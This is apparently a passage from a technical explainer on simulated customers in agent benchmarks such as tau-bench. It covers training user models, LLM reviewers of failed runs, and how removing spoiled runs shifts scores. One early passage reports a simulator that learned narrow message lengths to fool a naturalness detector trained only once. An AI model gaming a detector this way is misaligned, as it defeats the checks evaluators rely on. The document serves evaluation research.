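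The reward for sounding natural came from a second model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. The researchers retrained this detector every 25 steps. When they trained it only once, the simulator learned to fool it with a narrow range of message and conversation lengths, and the results were worse than with no reward for naturalness.

The finished model is called UserLM-2.0. A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's goals, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying the instruction, and fooled at least one of three detectors.

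| User | Goals conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| SFTUser-14B, an earlier trained model | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 is a clear advance over earlier trained models, but it would help less in τ-bench than the last column suggests. Most of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from sounding natural, which τ-bench doesn't grade. A "valid" conversation can also omit one goal in five, and a single omission can ruin a τ-bench run. When given seven goals, UserLM-2.0 conveyed 79% of them, and only 13% of its conversations were valid. The researchers also trained and tested it only in chats without tools, with one small model as the assistant.

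Mehri and colleagues instead used training to improve goal tracking. Their two smallest models learned to track their goals without a second model. Scores rose by about 9 points over the prompt alone on airline tasks but by only 1 to 3 points on retail tasks, even though the training included retail tasks and no airline tasks. The paper's largest gain, 14.1 points, was on the travel-booking tasks.

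A simulated customer can score well on these tests and still be unreliable. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of failure in simulated users, for example by removing their constraints or making them stop too early. Three existing sets of tests each detected only five or six of the ten. Users told to approve broken work even got higher combined scores than unmodified users.

### Money, variety and realism

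Message checking and goal tracking need extra model calls. If a simulator writes five drafts of every message, simulating the customer takes roughly five times as much compute before any checking. Tracking can take even more, because the second model updates each item separately after every exchange. With ten items and ten exchanges, tracking adds 100 calls per conversation.

A cheaper user model can offset some of this. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.18 per conversation as the customer and satisfied every criterion 78% of the time. Gemma-31B cost less than $0.02 and did so 85% of the time. One pass through all 375 tasks would cost about $69 with Sonnet and $7 with Gemma.

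Constraints could also make the customer's speech less varied, which would weaken a benchmark that repeats tasks to see how agents handle different wording. Mehri and colleagues found no loss of variety. After training, one measure of vocabulary diversity rose from 0.40 to 0.81 for their smallest model, while its naturalness rating barely changed. But training can also narrow a model's behaviour, as it did for the simulator that Gul and colleagues trained against a fixed detector.

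The most serious drawback may be that constraints make the simulated customer too orderly to resemble a real one. The telecom customer waits for each request, takes one action at a time and reports the result. Real customers press the wrong button, skip a step or say they have restarted the phone when they haven't. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't explicitly model the knowledge gap between an expert and a novice.

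Some of the telecom customers have a personality. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with a phone, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. They did about as well with customers who had no personality description as with the librarian, or worse, so a neutral customer is not necessarily easy to help.

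Strict disclosure rules can also make a simulated customer reveal too little. In the chatbot conversations that Gul and colleagues studied, real users revealed 56% of their goals in the first message, while two prompted assistants playing the user revealed 70% to 77%. The simulated customers tested by Zhou, Sun and colleagues also revealed too much too soon, but a customer who answers only specific questions would reveal less than real users do.

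## Should runs spoiled by the simulated customer be removed from the score?

Spoiled runs should be removed only if the same check covers passed and failed runs and the developer also publishes the score for all runs. A developer who drops failures caused by the simulated customer but keeps passes that came from the customer leaking information will report a score that is too high. Someone must also decide whose fault each failure was, and those decisions are hard to verify. In one study, removing runs raised an agent's success rate with real people from 61% to 75%, but customers' mistakes accounted for less than half of that rise.

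### How a language model reviews a run

Human annotators can read a few hundred conversations, but a benchmark may produce thousands, so Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review failed runs in *τ-Emotion-Bench*. The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains and gives the simulated customer an emotion, such as frustration or anxiety, without changing what the customer wants. A dissatisfied customer can also end the conversation by sending a marker.

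They adapted the reviewer from τ²-bench's conversation-review judge. For each failed run, the judge receives:

- the company's policy
- the user simulator's general guidelines
- the task instruction, including the emotion
- the answer key's sequence of actions
- the full conversation, with every tool call and its result

For each error, the judge lists the source (agent or customer), the severity, one or more fault types, the turn where it occurred and a short justification. An agent error is critical if it caused the failure or broke an important policy. If the simulated Ivan Hernandez accepted a refund to his credit card, a correct entry would list the customer as the source, give the turn where he accepted and cite his gift-card condition.

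Singh and colleagues examined 6,961 failed runs and flagged 449 customer turns as possible inventions. A language-model judge then compared each of these turns with the task instruction and confirmed 124 as customer errors. The paper reports this as 1.1% of failed runs, although 124 is 1.8% of 6,961. The two figures would agree if the 124 turns came from about 77 runs.

Both figures probably understate the customer's mistakes. The second check removes false alarms but can't recover errors that the first one missed. Both checks look for invented statements, so they can easily overlook a condition that the customer failed to mention. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which also played the customer in the main experiments, so it may miss mistakes that it tends to make.

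Another result in the same paper suggests that the simulated customer affects scores much more than one would expect from the 1.8% figure. When GLM-5.2 played the customer instead, every agent scored higher, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 55.9% to 77.5%. Removing 1.8% of DeepSeek's original failures would have raised its score by less than half a point. The two user models may differ in how readily they answer questions or lose patience, and a reviewer looking for errors wouldn't label either difference as one. Removing spoiled runs therefore can't make scores from different user models comparable.

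### Who checks the reviewer?

Kantharuban and Mueller used GPT-5.6 Terra to label the failed runs in their study with one primary cause each, based on the whole conversation, the task instruction and the success criteria. A researcher then reviewed the labels, corrected mistakes, merged overlapping categories and refined the definitions. They repeated this for three batches of 100 runs and ended with 16 categories: 12 for agent errors, three for customer errors and one for faults in the test environment.

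In the third batch, the researcher changed only one label in 100. The model then labelled the remaining failures without review. The 95% interval for the correction rate is about 0.2% to 5%, so the labels look accurate.

But the researcher had already seen the model's answer. A reader who is given a plausible explanation for a failure tends to find evidence for it, especially in a long transcript with several small mistakes. The single correction therefore shows how rarely the researcher objected to the model's labels, not how often the labels were right. Kantharuban and Mueller accurately call their figure a "non-correction rate".

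A second person would independently label the same runs without seeing the model's answers. A developer could also plant known customer errors in otherwise sound conversations and count how many the reviewer finds. This would measure missed errors, such as those in the telecom runs that Jain and Sandhu's judge wrongly approved.

Labeling a run with a single cause can also leave out what a developer needs to know before removing it. In one retail run, the customer switched between several identities, and the agent accepted one of the switches and disclosed that person's orders. The run is labeled as an agent error, which is reasonable because disclosing the orders was a serious mistake. But the customer had also abandoned its assigned role, and the label doesn't show whether a better agent could still have completed the task.

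The reviewer also relies on the answer key. If the key contradicts the company's policy, an agent that follows the policy will appear to have caused the failure.

### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 runs. A reviewer finds that the simulated customer caused 10 of the 30 failures, and that 5 of the 70 passes happened only because the customer leaked information.

| Treatment | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
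|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every run | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Drop the 10 spoiled failures | 70 | 90 | 78% |
| Drop the 10 spoiled failures and the 5 passes from leaks | 65 | 85 | 76% |
| Count all 15 as failures | 65 | 100 | 65% |
| Count all 15 as passes | 80 | 100 | 80% |

Dropping all 15 spoiled runs gives a score of 76%. This assumes that the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the other runs if the customer had behaved correctly. The last two rows don't depend on that assumption. If the reviewer's labels are right, the score with a faultless customer must lie between 65% and 80%.

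In this example, dropping only failures raises the score by less than two points more than dropping both kinds of run. The difference can be larger, because a reviewer who reads only failures may blame them on customer errors that had no effect. Suppose the customer makes a harmless mistake in 20 of 100 runs, and the agent passes 70% of runs with or without it. Six of those 20 runs fail. If the reviewer removes those six, the score rises to 70 out of 94, or 74%. Dropping all 20 leaves 56 passes out of 80, which is still 70%.

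A reviewer should therefore decide whether the customer followed its instruction before learning whether the run passed, and should apply the same rule to every run.

Removing spoiled runs can also change the mix of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% pass rate and no customer errors. The other half are hard, with a 60% pass rate when the customer is faultless, but the customer spoils 20% of those runs and they fail. Out of 100 runs, the agent passes 69. Removing the 10 spoiled runs gives 77%, which is higher than the 75% the agent would score with a faultless customer, because the remaining runs include more easy tasks than hard ones. A developer can avoid this bias by calculating the pass rate for each task from the remaining runs, then averaging over tasks.

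### What removal did to real scores

In the conversations with real people that Kantharuban and Mueller analysed, the agent GPT-5.2 succeeded 61% of the time. They also calculated an adjusted success rate:

adjusted success = successes / (successes + failures caused by the agent)

This leaves out failures attributed to the customer or the environment and gives 75%.

The published figures imply that, out of every 100 conversations, 61 succeeded, about 20 failed because of the agent, 8 because of the customer and 11 because of the environment. Removing only the customer's failures would raise the score from 61% to 66%. The rest of the rise to 75% comes from also removing the environment failures, which cover runs that reached the conversation limit and tools that didn't work as intended.

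Repeating the same calculation with different simulated customers tests whether removal isolates the agent's own performance. If it does, the adjusted scores should be similar, because the agent (GPT-5.2) and the tasks were the same throughout. The table shows four simulated customers without added personalities. The share of runs removed is calculated from the two success rates.

| Customer | Success, all runs | Adjusted success | Runs removed | Customer's share of failures |
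|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 61% | 75% | 19% | 21% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 70% | 81% | 14% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% | 84% | 52% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 53% | 25% | 35% |
| UserLM-8B, trained to write like a user | 22% | 70% | 69% | 75% |

The adjusted scores range from 53% to 84% depending on the simulated customer, far more than chance would explain. Some customers may lead the agent into mistakes that the reviewer then attributes to the agent. Removing runs also leaves a different mix of tasks for each customer. Kantharuban and Mueller warn that the adjusted scores come from separately selected samples, so they don't show how the agent performed on a common set of runs.

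The earlier estimate was that GPT 5.4 Mini causes a failure in 4% to 14% of conversations. These figures also narrow that estimate to about 9%.

A low share of failures attributed to the simulated customer is weak evidence that the customer is reliable if many other failures are attributed to the environment. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the customer's share of failures was 9%, but about 47 of every 100 runs failed for reasons the reviewer attributed to the environment. The customer may have caused some of these failures, because a customer who never finishes talking can push a run to the conversation limit.

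### Rerunning spoiled runs and reporting both scores

A developer can repeat a spoiled run until the simulated customer behaves correctly, instead of removing it. In the example with 10 spoiled failures and 5 passes caused by leaks, the agent would pass about 76% of the repeated runs, so the expected score is the same as after removal. Rerunning also leaves every task with enough runs to calculate pass^k.

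The number of extra runs depends on how often the check rejects a run. If it rejects 10%, each accepted run takes 1.11 attempts on average. Tasks on which the simulated customer repeatedly makes mistakes may need many more, so the developer has to limit the number of attempts.

Rerunning only the failures can inflate the agent's score. If the reviewer wrongly blames the simulated customer for a failure the agent caused, the agent gets another attempt and may pass by luck, while no passes are rerun to balance this. As with removal, the check for customer errors has to cover every run, including passes.

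Even a check that ignores a run's result can remove runs that the agent spoiled. If the agent transfers the customer to a human too soon, the customer may never mention its second request. A check based only on whether the customer communicated everything would remove this run, although the agent caused the omission.

Because every method depends on uncertain labels, the safest choice is to publish both the full and adjusted scores, along with the number of passes and failures removed for each agent. In the Japanese retail runs by Yano and colleagues, excluding the simulated customer's failures reversed the order of two agents. With both scores, a reader can see that the ranking depends on the reviewer's decisions.

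### Should agents have to cope with the customer's mistakes?

Yao and colleagues expect a good agent to cope with customers' mistakes. On this view, removing runs spoiled by the simulated customer makes the benchmark easier than the job. Real people caused 8 in 100 conversations to fail, which supports the argument because a company that deploys the agent can't exclude those customers.

After the simulated customer makes a critical error, no agent can reach the required end state. An agent that would pass 95% of the tasks fails the run, and so does one that would pass 20%. The result therefore can't show which agent is better. The agent may even have handled the mistake well, but it gets no credit because the grader accepts only one end state.

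This reply is convincing only for errors that really are critical. The agent could have prevented Mei Kovacs's mistake by offering only the right lamp, so her run shows something about the agent and should stay in the score. If the simulated Ivan forgets his gift-card condition and never mentions it, the agent cannot discover it, so the run is a better candidate for removal.

Removing spoiled runs could also hide a weakness in an agent, since some agents may provoke more simulator errors than others. Once the simulated customer has made a critical error, the run's grade is no longer evidence about the agent, but the error itself might be. A developer can check whether agents differ in this way by comparing their numbers of spoiled runs, which is another reason to publish the counts.

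### Difficult customers whose tasks remain solvable

A benchmark can test how agents cope with difficult customers without relying on accidental simulator errors. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* gives the simulated customer four kinds of difficult behaviour and keeps the task solvable in each case.

- **Unavailable services.** The customer makes extra requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The agent has to decline and complete the original task.
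- **Digressions.** The customer brings up unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The customer becomes angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long.
- **Incomplete messages.** The customer writes a few words or sends a message before finishing it.

A second language model divides the customer's goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the agent has received. If the customer sends "I want to res" and stops, the tracker marks the missing information as unsent, so the customer provides it later. If the customer tries to end the conversation before providing everything, the tracker makes sure the customer provides the rest. Another check stops the customer from leaving while the agent still has to carry out a change or is waiting for a confirmation.

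After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the customer communicated everything in its goal. If not, the researchers discard the run and generate a new one, regardless of whether the agent passed or failed the task. Reruns were rare on τ-bench, where 97.5% of conversations with the ordinary cooperative customer passed the check at the first attempt, as did 93.8% to 99.5% of those in which the customer combined two difficult behaviours.

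The table shows the success rates of three agents on 157 τ-bench tasks, averaged over four runs.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

Digressions reduced success the most. GPT-4.1-mini coped well with impatient customers and incomplete messages, but its success fell to between 33.8% and 40.9% when the customer showed two difficult behaviours at once. Because the customer still provided all the necessary information, these drops are better evidence about the agent than a failure after the customer forgets a condition.

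The limit of 30 steps per run may explain part of the drop, because the agent used some steps to answer digressions or apologize to an angry customer. The researchers concluded from their analysis that 30 steps were enough, but a smaller agent, GPT-4.1-nano, ran out of steps more often when the customer digressed. They also excluded eight tasks where the correct result was a transfer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers too readily and could have passed those tasks for the wrong reason.

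Success rates are also low with the cooperative customer, and the original airline and retail tasks contain many faulty answer keys. Even if the tracker makes sure that the customer conveys its goal, an agent can't solve a task whose answer key is wrong.

### Matching the mistakes of real people

Kantharuban and Mueller instead try to make simulated customers behave enough like real people that agents succeed and fail for the same reasons they would with real customers. If their method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), worked perfectly, the simulated customers' mistakes would be a realistic part of the test, and there would be no need to remove the affected runs.

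CUE converts a recorded conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent how the user behaves and writes. A small language model then turns these numbers into up to 15 instructions, such as "Use short, direct fragments when giving simple instructions or confirmations." The software adds the instructions and eight short writing samples to the simulator's usual prompt. CUE can imitate a particular person from a recording or generate new customers. The researchers trained it on conversations from 26 datasets, without showing it benchmark results.

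The results depended on the user model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE raised the agent's success from 40% to 73%. The human result was 61%, so the gap shrank from 21 points to 12. With GPT 5.4 Mini the gap stayed at about 9 points, and with Llama 3.1 8B it grew.

In one retail task, the CUE customer closely matched a real participant by choosing the same wrong earbuds. The customer has to exchange a pair of earbuds for the cheapest pair that is among the other items in the same order and has the same water resistance as the rest. The correct pair costs $232.49. The real participant asked only for the cheapest option with that resistance and accepted a $226.49 pair from outside the order, so the run failed. The CUE customer stated the condition correctly at first but chose the $226.49 pair when the agent offered both. The ordinary simulated customer chose the correct pair.

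CUE reproduced the human mistake without being told to, but not reliably. The CUE customer succeeded in two further attempts at the same task.

Mistakes like this one can help a company predict results with its own customers if the simulator makes them about as often as those customers do, but they make it harder to compare two agents' ability.

### Why do two studies blame real people so differently?

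In runs with real people, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failures to the person, while Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 21%. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% intervals don't overlap. The first is about 48% to 75%, based on 45 failures, and the second is about 16% to 27%, based on roughly 190.

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, which passed 45% of its runs with American participants, while GPT-5.2 passed 61%. Customers should normally cause a larger share of failures when the agent is better, but their share was much lower with GPT-5.2. The gap is even wider as a share of all conversations. People caused failures in roughly 34% of conversations with GPT-4o, if the 45 failures are typical, and in about 8% with GPT-5.2.

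GPT-5.2 may have prevented some customer mistakes. In the published excerpts, it often lists the item, price and refund method before asking the customer to confirm, which gives them a chance to notice an error. The participants and tasks also differed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, whose study supplied the GPT-5.2 conversations, screened out careless role-play and included airline tasks, while Seshadri and colleagues used a small retail set with many very hard tasks.

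The share of failures blamed on the customer also depends on the labelling rules. Kantharuban and Mueller attributed about 27% of the human failures to the environment, whereas Seshadri and colleagues put only 1 of 45 in their "other" category. In one example labelled as an environment failure, the customer kept asking about the price of different flight options until the conversation reached its limit. Another reviewer might have blamed the customer. If all the environment failures counted against the customer, the customer's share would rise from 21% to 48%.

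The boundary between agent and customer errors is also uncertain. In one run of the earbud task, the agent offered several pairs, and the customer chose the one that was not in the order by typing its item number. The run is labeled an agent error because the agent offered that pair. In an airline run, the customer gave the wrong reservation and asked for the wrong number of bags. That run is labeled a customer error because the agent followed explicit instructions. Both labels are defensible, but the agent in the earbud run was also following the customer's explicit choice.

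A reviewer would reach 62% only by blaming the customer for every environment failure and for about a quarter of the failures now attributed to the agent. Labelling rules could therefore explain the whole gap in shares, but only if nearly all the doubtful cases were blamed on the customer. Even then, people would have caused failures in about 24% of conversations with GPT-5.2, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. Differences in the agents, tasks and participants probably explain part of this. Having the same reviewers label both sets of conversations under the same rules would show how much.
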